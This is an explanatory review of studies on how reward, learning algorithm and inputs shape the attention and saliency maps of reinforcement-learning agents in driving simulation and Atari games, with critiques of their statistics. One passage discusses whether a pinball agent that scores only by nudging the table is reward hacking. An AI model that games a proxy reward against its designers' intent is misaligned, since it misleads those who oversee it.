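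A bigger problem for comparisons between agents is that attention shares must sum to 100%. Suppose the scores of the minimal agent's route tokens fell enough to reduce their share from 33.5% to 16.4%, and no other scores changed. The other categories' combined share would grow from 66.5% to 83.6%, so each would rise by a factor of $83.6/66.5=1.26$. Attention to other road users would rise from 4.2% to 5.3%, and attention to the road from 42.7% to 53.7%.

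These values are close to the complete agent's 5.6% and 52.1%. About three quarters of its extra attention to other road users could therefore result simply from its reduced attention to the route. The calculation is rough because it treats an average over many drives as a single set of weights, but it shows that a higher percentage does not necessarily mean the network learned anything new about traffic.

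### Why attention to the route rises and then halves

The researchers conclude that agents attend more to the route when more of the reward concerns navigation. The change from the basic to the minimal reward fits this well. An agent rewarded for neither making progress nor staying on the route gives the route tokens 7.1% of its attention, while an agent rewarded for both gives them 33.5%.

But the change from the minimal to the complete reward contradicts the simple version of the claim. According to the formulas, the complete reward has the same two navigation terms with the same coefficients, yet attention to the route halves. Navigation is, however, a smaller share of the complete reward. Progress is the only way to earn a positive reward under the minimal version, while the complete version also gives 0.2 for a comfortable step, as much as for a step with progress.

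Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute the drop to the time-to-collision penalty, which they believe redirects attention towards other road users. The averages offer little support for this, because other road users gained only 1.4 of the 17.1 percentage points that the route lost. The road gained 9.4, and the agent's own vehicle and the traffic lights together gained the remaining 6.3. The complete reward also adds comfort and speed terms, which both depend on how the agent's own vehicle moves. To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers would need to train agents on the minimal reward plus only that penalty.

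The three agents may not have trained with the same navigation terms. Benabdelouahad and colleagues trained the complete agent themselves but obtained the other two from the V-Max team. Their formula sets the penalty for leaving the route at 0.2, whereas Charraut and colleagues give 0.6. If the minimal agent trained with the higher penalty, it had a stronger incentive to follow the route, and part of the drop could be due to that difference rather than to the new terms.

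The value for the basic agent is also less certain than the other two because it comes from only 3 drives with 157 time steps, while the other agents each completed more than 3,600 steps over 50 drives. The basic agent crashed in two of its three drives, which would be very unlikely in a random sample for an agent with an accuracy near 97%. The three drives were probably unusually hard, or this agent was worse than average.

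On s002, the only drive where the study reports road attention for all three agents, the differences are much smaller. The basic agent gave the road 47.6% of its attention, the complete agent 41.9% and the minimal agent 40.2%. The researchers say the basic agent attends more to the road to compensate for lacking route guidance, but its input does contain the route, and the 7.1% of attention it gave the route is twice what an even spread over the tokens would give. Route points also show where the lane leads, so they can help a car stay on the road even when nothing rewards following the route.

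### Correlations within a drive

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also tested whether attention to other road users rises with danger. They converted the shortest time to collision with any nearby road user into a risk score:

$$\mathcal R=\operatorname{clip}\left(1-\frac{\text{TTC}}{3},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Risk is 0 when a collision is at least three seconds away and 1 at the moment of impact. For each drive, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between risk and attention. It depends only on the order of the values, so it equals 1 if attention rises with every rise in risk, by any amount.

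Pooling all drives into one calculation can hide a relationship that holds within each drive. Suppose risk on a quiet road takes the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 while attention to other road users is 5, 6 and 7%. On a busy street, risk is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and attention is 2, 3 and 4%, perhaps because the street also has many traffic lights. The rank correlation is +1 within each drive but −0.54 over all six moments, because the busy street has higher risk and lower attention throughout.

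The researchers therefore combined the correlations of the separate drives using Fisher's z-transform:

$$z_i=\operatorname{arctanh}\rho_i,\qquad \bar\rho=\tanh\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\right)$$

Correlations can't exceed 1, so they bunch together near that limit. The transform stretches them onto an unbounded scale, where averages and confidence intervals work better. For two drives with correlations of 0.77 and 0.30, the transformed values are 1.02 and 0.31. Their mean is 0.665, which converts back to a combined correlation of 0.58, compared with an ordinary average of 0.535.

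For the complete agent, the combined correlation was +0.291 (95% confidence interval +0.125 to +0.442) across the 31 drives in which risk varied enough to measure a relationship. The pooled correlation, which covered all 50 drives, was +0.088. The researchers describe the pooled value as a 3.3-fold underestimate, but some of the difference may come from the different sets of drives. Pooling the same 31 drives would show how much of it is due to the method.

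The positive relationship looks real for this agent. The confidence interval reflects the differences between drives, and would be about four times narrower if it were based only on the number of time steps. Controlling for the number of road users in view only lowered the correlation from 0.262 to 0.247. The claim that 81% of the individual correlations are significant is weaker, because measurements a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a standard test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence.

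In 16 drives where the correlation between attention and risk was above 0.3, the complete agent's attention to other road users rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. The minimal agent's rose from 2.5% to 4.6%, a larger relative increase. The researchers picked these drives because attention rose with risk in them, so the percentages don't indicate how large the increase typically is. However, the minimal agent's increase shows that an agent can learn to respond to danger without a time-to-collision penalty.

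Attention that responds strongly to risk also does not make an agent safe. On s002, the basic agent's attention followed the rising risk almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, but the agent crashed after 39 steps. The correlation was 0.77 for both the complete and minimal agents.

The risk score may miss some dangers. To calculate time to collision, the study defines closing speed as the difference between the two vehicles' speeds, multiplied by the cosine of an angle. If this angle is the difference between their headings, the closing speed is zero for an oncoming car at the same speed and for any car crossing at a right angle. The score would then include no risk from either car and would mainly measure the danger of hitting a vehicle ahead that is traveling in the same direction.

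### "Vigilance" when nothing is wrong

In calm phases, when risk is below 0.2, a collision is more than 2.4 seconds away and the time-to-collision penalty is zero. Benabdelouahad and colleagues found that the complete agent still often attended more to other road users than the minimal agent did, which they call a "vigilance prior". The term refers only to a higher average attention weight, not to alertness like a driver's.

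The idea is plausible, because a car that starts tracking the vehicle ahead early can avoid a penalty two seconds later. A penalty that starts before impact also gives the agent many more chances to learn than a penalty for collisions alone.

The reported gap of +151% greatly overstates the evidence, though, because it averages only the drives in which the complete agent showed higher attention, which guarantees a positive result. Those were 16 of the 26 drives with enough calm time for both agents. The other ten showed no gap or a reversed one. If each drive were equally likely to favour either agent, at least 16 of 26 would favour the complete agent about 16% of the time.

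Relative gaps also become very large when the baseline is small. On drive s016, attention was 4.2% for the complete agent and 0.6% for the minimal agent, a reported gap of +564%. Without this drive, the average gap falls to about +123% across the remaining 15. On s002, attention was 14.4% for the complete agent and 7.7% for the minimal agent. The reported gap there was +86%, although the difference in percentage points was almost twice as large as on s016.

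Because attention shares add up to a fixed total, attention to the route explains part of the difference even in the positive cases. On s002, the complete agent gave the route about 16% of its attention and the minimal agent about 33%. If the minimal agent had also given the route 16% and spread the remainder proportionally over the other categories, its attention to other road users would have risen from 7.7% to about 9.7%. The complete agent gave them 14.4%, so it attended to them considerably more on that drive even after this correction. The researchers could apply the same correction to all 26 drives by calculating attention to other road users as a share of the attention not given to the route.

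Another difficulty is that the agents drive differently, so after a few steps they no longer receive the same input. If one car follows the vehicle ahead more closely, its attention may differ because of its position. Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison uncontrolled. They also report that the gap is present from the first step. The first step is more informative than the rest of the drive because both cars have just repeated the same second of human driving and should receive identical input. Averaging the first-step difference over all 50 drives would be a fairer test, and running both networks on one car's recorded input would extend the test to whole drives.

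### Opposite correlations on the same drive

In five drives, attention to other road users rose with risk in the complete agent and fell with risk in the minimal agent. The study gives the correlations for three:

| Drive | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|
| s023 | +0.61 | −0.39 |
| s000 | +0.62 | −0.08 |
| s027 | +0.30 | −0.46 |

Benabdelouahad and colleagues consider these reversals the most valuable cases because they seem to indicate a different strategy, not just a stronger or weaker version of the same one. They suggest that when there is danger, the minimal agent attends to the road to plan a way around the danger, while the complete agent watches the other vehicles. They argue that only the reward can have caused the reversal because the agents share an architecture, training data and initialisation seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights.

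The opposite correlations could still be due to chance, even though the agents shared a seed. Different rewards lead the agents to take different actions and collect different experiences, so a small early difference can grow during training. Two agents trained on the same reward from different seeds might also show opposite correlations on some drives. The study reports accuracy over three seeds but attention for only one agent per reward, so it doesn't show how much attention varies between seeds.

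The reversals could also arise because the agents' drives diverge. Each correlation uses the risk that the agent itself encountered, so a car that brakes early and one that swerves produce different series of risk values from the same starting scene. The reversals also vary in strength. A correlation of −0.08 over at most 80 time steps is indistinguishable from zero, so s023 and s027 are the clearer examples. To test the proposed explanation, researchers could move or remove another vehicle in the input and measure whether the minimal agent changes its steering less than the complete agent does.

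### Checking a reward by its effect on attention

Benabdelouahad and colleagues propose using attention as a practical check on whether a reward has the intended effect. They claim only that reward shapes attention weights, and leave aside the dispute over whether those weights explain an agent's decisions. Even this narrower claim needs evidence from more agents per reward. The difference in route attention between the minimal and complete agents is reliable for those two networks over 50 drives, but the study can't show how much of it would recur in agents trained with new seeds.

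A designer who wanted to use the check would also need to know how much attention is enough. The complete agent did not have the better record on these drives, even though it gives more attention to other road users, which looks safer. Eight of its 50 drives ended early because of a collision or an off-road event, while the study reports no early endings for the minimal agent on the same scenarios. The complete reward's average accuracy implies about one failure in 50 drives. The cause is unclear, and the counts may be incomplete, since the minimal agent's drives total 3,718 steps and 50 full drives would produce 4,000.

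The study did not include a reward with a deliberate fault, so it can't show whether attention would expose one. The complete reward may have an accidental fault, however. It uses the same formula for time to collision as the risk score. If that formula leaves out oncoming and crossing vehicles, the agent received no early penalty for approaching them, and the correlations between attention and risk would leave them out too.

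Simpler checks, including sanity checks and ordinary performance measures, can also expose faults in a reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox (2021) applied sanity checks to published driving rewards and found widespread flaws. Charraut and colleagues tested a reward that gave 0.5 for every comfortable step and also encouraged speed. Under this reward, 35% of drives were comfortable, compared with 50% under the navigation reward. They suggest that the incentive to drive fast outweighed the comfort term.

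Such conflicts are a risk whenever a reward adds up many terms. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) note in *CaRL* that such rewards are common in reinforcement learning for driving, and they propose instead a reward based mainly on completing the route. Having fewer terms would also make it easier to trace a change in attention to its cause.

Attention would prove useful as a check if it revealed a fault that these methods missed. To test this, researchers could train several agents on a sound reward and several on a reward with a hidden flaw that left accuracy, distance and comfort about the same. Analysts who did not know which reward each agent had would then have to identify the faulty group from attention alone and predict a situation in which its agents would drive badly.

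## How the algorithm and the senses available also move attention

A change in attention is evidence about the reward only if nothing else could have caused it. The learning algorithm and the kinds of input an agent receives can also change what it attends to. Beylier and colleagues studied both in experiments that kept the reward function fixed, and attention still changed a great deal.

### Four algorithms with the same rewards

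The researchers trained ten agents for each combination of four algorithms and four Atari games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man). Within each game, all agents had the same reward and the same network up to the last hidden layer.

Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, train a policy directly. The third, DQN (deep Q-network), instead estimates the return $Q(o,a)$ that will follow each action $a$ after observation $o$, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards

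$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(o',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $o'$ is the next observation, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. QR-DQN works similarly but estimates the spread of possible returns as well as their average.

In Breakout, the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Under all four algorithms, the agents' attention first moved away from the bricks and the displayed score and towards the ball and the paddle, before their results noticeably improved. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents shifted attention back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of it, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents.

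Differences in skill can't explain this gap for QR-DQN agents, which scored about 400 points, roughly as many as A2C and PPO agents. They might explain it for DQN agents, which levelled off at about 200. Attention to the bricks may also help an agent play well. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, had already linked a late shift of attention in Breakout to the useful strategy of digging tunnels through the wall.

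The algorithms also produced distinct attention profiles in the other games. ANOSIM gave an $R$ of 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, each with $p=0.01$. Changing the algorithm separated the profiles almost as much as changing the version of two-ball Pong, which gave an $R$ of 0.97.

Beylier and colleagues count settings as part of each algorithm, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule. Learning rates differed by a factor of up to 14. The discount factor was 0.98 for PPO and 0.99 for the others, so a reward 50 steps away counted 36% as much as an immediate one in PPO and 61% as much in the rest. But the discount factor can't explain the split in attention to the bricks, because A2C used the same value as DQN and QR-DQN.

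The profiles may also measure slightly different things, because they trace the network's output back to the picture, and a DQN's output is an estimate of future points. The remaining bricks determine how many points are left to win, so a good estimate must depend on them even if the best move does not. Only a behavioural test can show whether the agents' play also depends on the bricks.

### Recolouring the bricks

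Beylier and colleagues carried out such a test by changing the colour of the bricks and measuring the relative change in score:

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{perturbed}}-r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

$\Delta r$ is the relative change in an agent's score, so a drop from 400 to 20 gives −0.95. The researchers tested all ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps, averaging over ten games each time. For DQN and QR-DQN, $\Delta r$ approached −1, meaning near-complete failure. For A2C and PPO, it stayed around 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above it, a similar number of pixels, and found no measurable effect on any algorithm.

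The control shows that not every change to the picture makes DQN and QR-DQN agents fail. A2C and PPO agents could still play with the new colour, so it probably didn't simply hide the ball. The attention profile had therefore pointed to a real weakness that didn't show in the ordinary score.

The way DQN chooses actions may make this weakness worse. Suppose the network estimates a return of 10.2 for moving left and 10.0 for moving right. Most of each estimate reflects the general state of the game, including the bricks, and only the difference of 0.2 determines the move. If an unfamiliar brick colour lowers the first estimate by 3% and leaves the second unchanged, the agent wrongly moves right. The experiment did not test this possible explanation.

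The share of attention an object receives doesn't show how much an agent depends on it. A2C and PPO agents gave the bricks about a fifth of their attention, yet recolouring the bricks made no difference. SmoothGrad assigned even more attention to the bricks in these agents than the other saliency methods did, so someone who relied on it alone could have wrongly predicted that recolouring would hurt the agents. Recolouring also tests only the bricks' appearance. Researchers would have to remove individual bricks to find out whether the agents use the arrangement of the wall. No behavioural test examined the differences between algorithms in the other three games.

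### How a replay buffer can hold attention on the bricks

DQN and QR-DQN store past steps of play in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, while A2C and PPO train on recent play and discard it. Beylier and colleagues suspected that this reuse amplifies rare but informative events and ties attention to the brick patterns that accompany them. They trained DQN and QR-DQN agents in Breakout with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, with three agents per setting.

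In DQN agents, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small replay buffers, close to the level in A2C and PPO, to about 60% with larger ones. The agents with small buffers also withstood the recolouring better, at a similar level of performance. Attention therefore changed without any change in the reward or the algorithm, though three agents per setting is a small sample.

The experiment supports the link with the buffer, but probably not because the buffer repeats rare events. In the main experiment, DQN drew 32 stored steps for every 4 new ones. A step stays in a buffer of size $N$ until $N$ new steps have been added, and the agent makes $8N$ draws in that time. If it samples evenly, each draw has a $1/N$ chance of picking that step, so the agent uses the step 8 times on average, whatever the buffer's size. A larger buffer only spreads those uses over a longer period.

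A larger buffer holds a wider variety of situations. One hundred steps cover a short stretch of play in which the wall hardly changes, so the agent can't use the bricks to tell which stored situations are worth more. A buffer of 100,000 steps includes both full and nearly empty walls, so the remaining bricks help to predict future points. An agent that learns to estimate returns from this mixture therefore has a reason to attend to the bricks. Beylier and colleagues make the related point that a small buffer keeps the training data closer to the agent's current play.

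The variety of walls can't fully explain the difference between the two pairs of algorithms. A2C and PPO agents also encountered many different walls because they played 100 games in parallel, although only their critics had to predict returns from those walls.

The account is weaker still for QR-DQN, where buffer size had a less pronounced effect. Beylier and colleagues conclude that other factors may contribute to QR-DQN's sensitivity to the bricks. Unlike DQN, it estimates a spread of returns, and it trained on larger samples and at half the learning rate. The buffer experiment varied none of these, so it can't show which matters.

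### A simulated arm with two senses

The same researchers also trained PPO agents to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and 5 joints. The agents received both visual input and *proprioception*, the sense of the body's own position and movement, given here as numbers such as joint angles.

In one task, the arm had to reach a gamepad and use its joystick to park a toy car within ten seconds. Early in training, the reward came mainly from moving the arm towards the joystick, and attention to proprioception rose. Once the agents began to earn reward for parking, attention shifted to vision, which shows the car and the parking space.

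The reward function stayed the same throughout, but the part of it the agents could earn changed. This fits the idea that attention follows the source of reward. Another explanation may be that a network takes longer to learn to use images than joint angles. Researchers could distinguish between the two by training agents on the reaching reward alone. If attention still moved to vision, the parking reward would not be the cause.

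In the other task, a screen showed a colour and the arm had to press the matching one of four buttons within four seconds. The agents attended more to proprioception than to vision. They needed the screen to know which button to press, but the buttons never moved, so they could find each one by arm position alone.

Beylier and colleagues then trained new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. These agents attended more to the buttons ($p=0.009$), but their average score was −4.5, compared with 76.4 for agents with fixed buttons. Because the new agents had mostly failed at their task while the others had mastered theirs, the extra attention may reflect the need to see the buttons, incomplete learning, or both.

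The researchers suggest that the agents' reliance on proprioception may be overfitting to a redundant cue. A more direct test would take agents trained with fixed buttons, move the buttons, and record whether the agents reach for the old positions. Even if they did, neglecting the buttons would be a fault only if the designer wanted the agents to handle buttons that move.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of agents. The main text mentions three per task, while a figure caption mentions ten. The reported test results fit two groups of ten. The difference between the groups was 1.31 standard deviations, which gives

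$$t=1.31\times\sqrt{\frac{10}{2}}\approx2.93$$

With 18 degrees of freedom, this corresponds to the reported $p=0.009$.

Beylier and colleagues repeated the comparison with the gradient method. Attention to the buttons was again higher on average when the buttons moved, but they report the test as inconclusive, with $p>0.01$. They don't give the exact value, so it could be just above 0.01 or far above it. The original result was only just below 0.01. The effect is plausible, but much less secure than the brick result.

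### Agents' attention and human gaze

Earlier research compared the attention of agents with that of people. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; published at NeurIPS 2021) used eye-tracking data from expert players of six Atari games to train a network that predicts where a person would look in any frame. The paper compared these predictions with saliency maps of PPO agents, which were made by blurring parts of the picture.

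The average correlation between agents' attention maps and human gaze maps rose from 0.170 in untrained agents to 0.320 in trained ones. Over the course of training, an agent's similarity to human gaze also correlated with its score, at 0.813 on average. Both increase with training, so they would correlate even if human-like attention didn't cause better play. Because attention changes with training even when the reward stays the same, a comparison between rewards could mislead if one group of agents has learned its task and the other hasn't.

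The researchers also changed the discount factor without changing the points the game awarded. In Breakout, agents with $\gamma=0.9$ attended mainly to the ball, those with $\gamma=0.9999$ mainly to the display of remaining lives, and those with $\gamma=0.99$ to both. The number of lives affects rewards only much later, and a reward 50 steps away keeps 0.5% of its value under $\gamma=0.9$, compared with 99.5% under $\gamma=0.9999$. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents with $\gamma=0.9$ focused on an approaching enemy, while those with higher values focused on the oxygen bar. The agents with $\gamma=0.9$ scored 15% more than those with the default of 0.99.

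The discount factor is usually listed among an algorithm's settings, but it changes which returns the agent tries to maximise. Two agents that are rewarded in the same way but have different discount factors are effectively pursuing different goals, so an experiment on reward must either hold the discount factor constant or treat it as part of the reward.

Guo and colleagues also used human gaze to sort agents' mistakes. They collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' attention in these frames was less human-like than usual, and they missed enemies that people look at. In Ms. Pac-Man it was more human-like than usual, so the agents apparently attended to the right ghost but still made the wrong move. *CR-Eyes* (2026), a later paper that models how people look at Atari games, describes a similar gap in an agent that picked out its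 own character as relevant but still played badly.

Human gaze is an imperfect standard for judging an agent's attention. People can remember an object without looking at it, and they may care about things the game doesn't reward. Guo and colleagues therefore used a second measure that penalises an agent for missing what people look at, but not for also attending to other things. They also caution that saliency maps are better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

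In one of their checks, saliency maps from PPO agents that differed only in their random seed had an average correlation of 0.924. This suggests that attention may vary little between training runs, which matters for the driving study because it compared only one agent per reward. However, the driving study used a different architecture and measure of attention. The wide blur also smooths the maps, which may make them look more alike.

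### Comparisons that would isolate the reward

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) concludes that a curiosity bonus broadens attention, but its results can't show what curiosity contributed. The five agents it compared on CoinRun, a platform game, differed in their algorithms as well as their rewards, and one had a different architecture. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, and it describes the DQN agent's attention as "narrower" in one place and "diffuse" in another.

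A usable comparison would train many agents per reward with the same algorithm, settings, network and inputs, in an environment that behaves the same way under every reward. Two-ball Pong would meet these conditions if the second ball always rebounded off the opponent and only the points it earned differed between rewards. Researchers should then measure attention on the same frames, both after equal training and at equal skill. Repeating the experiment with DQN, using one small and one large replay buffer, would show whether the reward's effect on attention depends on the algorithm.

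In a stricter version, researchers could record one large set of games as a fixed replay buffer, label every step with two different rewards, and train one group of DQN agents on each set of labels without letting them play. Both groups would learn from identical pictures and actions, so only the reward labels could cause a systematic difference in attention. Reward normally also shapes attention by leading agents into different situations, which this design would exclude. Researchers could estimate how much those situations contribute by comparing the results with those of ordinary training.

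## Strategies read from saliency maps, and tests of such readings

A controlled experiment can show that reward changed an agent's attention, but not which strategy that attention reflects. Researchers began inferring Atari agents' strategies in the mid-2010s, mostly by watching saliency maps alongside the game. Some of the strategies they described were surprising and may well be real, but for several years hardly anyone tested whether the agents used them.

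### The pinball agent that nudged the table

In Video Pinball, the player can hit the ball with flippers or nudge the table, and the game penalises too much nudging as a "tilt". Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a DQN agent that played only by nudging. It moved the ball through a pipe at the top right four times, which earned an extra ball. It then took the ball to a second pipe at the top left and bounced it through repeatedly, scoring each time without causing a tilt.

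The maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, changed with the play. At first the relevance was on the ball and the right-hand pipe, then also on icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass it moved to the left-hand pipe. The flippers never received any relevance.

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that this strategy is easier to see in the maps than by watching the game, because a viewer can't readily see that the agent ignores the flippers. But counting the agent's button presses would show whether it uses them, without any map. The maps are more useful for the icons, since they suggest that the agent tracks its progress towards the extra ball. One could test this by changing the icons after the second pass and checking whether the agent leaves for the other pipe too early.

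Whether the nudging is reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted. If the aim was a high score in this program, the agent achieved it within the rules and the reward was not flawed. If the aim was to play pinball as people do on a physical table, the score was a poor proxy, because a real machine would tilt after a few strong movements. An agent that doesn't use the flippers would probably do worse on a real machine than an ordinary player, which would count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. Even then, the simplest repair might be a stricter tilt mechanism rather than a new reward. Nobody had asked for realistic pinball, so the nudging is better described as play within the rules.

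### Watching the tunnel strategy emerge in Breakout

Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall and send the ball through it to bounce along the top, which scores points quickly. To find out when this strategy appears, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six DQN agents and saved each network 200 times, once every 100,000 updates. They showed all the saved networks the same frames from a game played by a fully trained agent. For each object, they divided its share of the relevance by its share of the input, as in the driving study's corrected measure, so an even spread would score 1.

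The ball gained relevance first and the paddle soon after. The tunnel's relevance began to rise around the 40th or 50th save and levelled off around the 80th. A smaller network, with one fully connected layer instead of two, learned to follow the ball but returned it only three times out of four. Its relevance on the tunnel never rose, which is consistent with tunnel relevance being part of the digging strategy.

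The tunnel's relevance is hard to interpret because a tunnel consists of missing bricks and is therefore black. At the first layer, the researchers used the $w^2$-rule, which can give a black pixel relevance merely because it shares an image patch with something important. Some of the tunnel's relevance may therefore have come from the bricks beside it. Beylier and colleagues found that DQN agents' attention returns to the bricks late in training, and this general attention to the wall could produce a similar curve. Gradient maps of the six agents placed no weight on the tunnel. Measuring the relevance of a gap of the same size elsewhere in the wall would help settle whether the tunnel itself matters.

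The same paper properly tests what its maps suggest, but only for an image classifier. The maps suggested that the classifier recognised horses by a source tag printed on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier's decision weakened considerably. When they pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". They did not run a comparable test on the Atari agents.

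### The Pong "kill shot"

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

Their blur-based saliency maps led them to a different explanation. While the ball approached, the agent appeared to attend to little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. After the shot, saliency centred on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that works because Pong is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

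A weakness of this reading is that the agent's network has a memory, but the method blurs only the current frame. An agent that remembers where the ball was and how fast it was moving can predict its position, so blurring one frame may change little even if the agent depends completely on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues found that the memory seemed most influential just before the ball reached the paddle.

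The second weakness is that the explanation would fit almost any map. In this explanation, the focus on the ball after the shot makes sense because neither paddle can affect the outcome any more. But by then the agent can't affect the ball either, so the ball's position is just as useless for winning the point. If the maps had highlighted the ball before the shot and nothing afterwards, that would have made sense too.

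A year later, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, described a similar agent. It won all 100 test games 21–0, and after the opening round it scored every point with the same shot. A less-trained agent, which averaged a lead of about 15 points, followed the ball with its paddle. The repeated shot is good behavioural evidence that such agents settle into a routine, but it doesn't show that they do so without tracking the ball, because an agent that tracks the ball would also repeat itself if the ball always took the same path.

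### A planted clue

Greydanus and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer beforehand. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, one of which lit up to show an expert agent's most likely action. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions. Control agents received the same training, but their hint pixels had random values, so they had to learn from the game itself.

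After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the agents with useful hints from the control agents by watching them play. In all three games, however, the saliency maps clearly showed that the agents with useful hints attended to the hint pixels, while the control agents attended to the game.

The researchers then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. Converted from percentages, the answers were:

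| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Agent that used hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

When shown the maps, 21 of the 31 students also named the hint pixels as the hint-using agent's main source of information. This is better evidence than the researchers' own judgement, because the students had to find the flaw themselves. But 13 of the 31 didn't pick the control agent as more robust. The survey also had no group that watched the plain videos twice, so some students may have changed their minds just because they had a second look.

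A planted flaw is stronger evidence than an interpretation because it can reveal that a map is wrong. If the maps had looked the same for both kinds of agent, the method would have failed, whereas no map of the kill shot could have exposed a failure in this way. The control agents matter just as much, because they show that the maps don't highlight a row of bright pixels merely for being there. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency maps.

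The test was still easy, because the hints gave the full answer and sat in a corner away from every other object. The agents also learned by imitation rather than from reward, so the test shows that saliency maps can reveal a spurious cue, but not whether they can reveal a fault in a reward.

### From a map to a suspicion about the reward

Greydanus and colleagues also observed that several partly trained agents in Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player, seemed to follow the changing look of the corridors and ignore the ghosts. This led them to examine the reward, which was zero, not negative, when a ghost caught the agent. They suggest that this gave the agent too little information to learn that ghosts are bad.

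The map was useful here because it led someone to check the reward function, but the diagnosis remains a guess. An agent that is caught still loses all the points it could have earned later, so the reward favours avoiding ghosts, though less directly than a penalty would. And the PPO agents that Guo and colleagues studied in the same game apparently attended to the right ghost just before losing a life. To test the diagnosis, researchers could train one group of agents with a penalty for being caught and one without, then compare how much each group attends to ghosts and how long it survives.

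### How many readings had anyone tested?

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, counted how often researchers had tested such readings. Of 90 papers that cited the original work on four kinds of saliency map for game agents, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, researchers treated salient areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the behaviour. They gave further evidence for only 3 of the 46 claims (7%).

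Atrey and colleagues list eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues, including the ones about the kill shot, and all eight were untested. Some claims would be hard to test at all. For example, Atrey and colleagues mention a claim that an agent in Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it's unclear what observation could disprove it.

All three claims with further evidence held up. Researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it, and the agent went past without eating it. A Space Invaders agent kept shooting from the left after researchers inverted the formation that had made this useful. A Seaquest agent appeared not to understand its oxygen supply, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation. These three results are weak evidence for the other 43 claims, because researchers may be more likely to test,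 or to publish, the readings they are surest of.

The 7% also comes from a small, old sample of only Atari claims that leaves out Lapuschkin and colleagues, so it shouldn't be taken as the share of the field's claims that are tested today.

### Three experiments on the game itself

Atrey and colleagues then tested three readings of their own, using agents trained with A2C. They objected to relying on blurs and grey patches, which create pictures the game could never produce. Instead, they used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that draws a normal frame after a researcher moves objects or changes the score.

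| Reading | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Breakout agent aims at tunnels | Moved or mirrored the wall, in some cases with the ball and paddle | Saliency on the tunnel changed with its location |
| An Amidar agent uses the displayed score to find its way | Reset, randomised, froze or reversed the score | The agent earned less, but saliency on the score barely changed |
| An Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies | Moved enemies closer or further away | Hardly any effect on the enemies' saliency |

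In Breakout, saliency weakened when the researchers moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right. A general habit of aiming at tunnels should have produced similar saliency wherever the tunnel was, so this result counts against that reading. The agent could still have learned to aim at a tunnel in one familiar place. The experiment measured only saliency, and counting how often the agent hit the ball into the moved tunnel would have tested the aiming itself.

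In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers suspected that the agent used the score as a kind of clock to look up its next move. They changed the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 games with each change. The agent did worse in all four cases, typically because it died early, yet the saliency on the score followed nearly the same course as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, so it accounted for at most about 7% of the variation.

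Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence that saliency does not determine behaviour. It shows that the amount of saliency can't predict how much a change will harm an agent. But the map had highlighted the score, and changing the score harmed the agent, so the map correctly identified something the agent used. The digits in Dual Pong gave the same result. The paper is also inconsistent about the correlations. The text describes all but one as insignificant, but all but one are significant according to the p-values in the appendix.

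The results of the third experiment are less clear than the main text suggests. Object saliency, which masks one object at a time, showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player. With blurring, the appendix shows that all five enemies were more salient when closer to the player in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the relationship was detectable for only one enemy, with a correlation of −0.13. Distance was therefore probably not the main cause of the correlations in ordinary play. Enemies might, for example, come close to the player mostly in parts of the board where everything is more salient.

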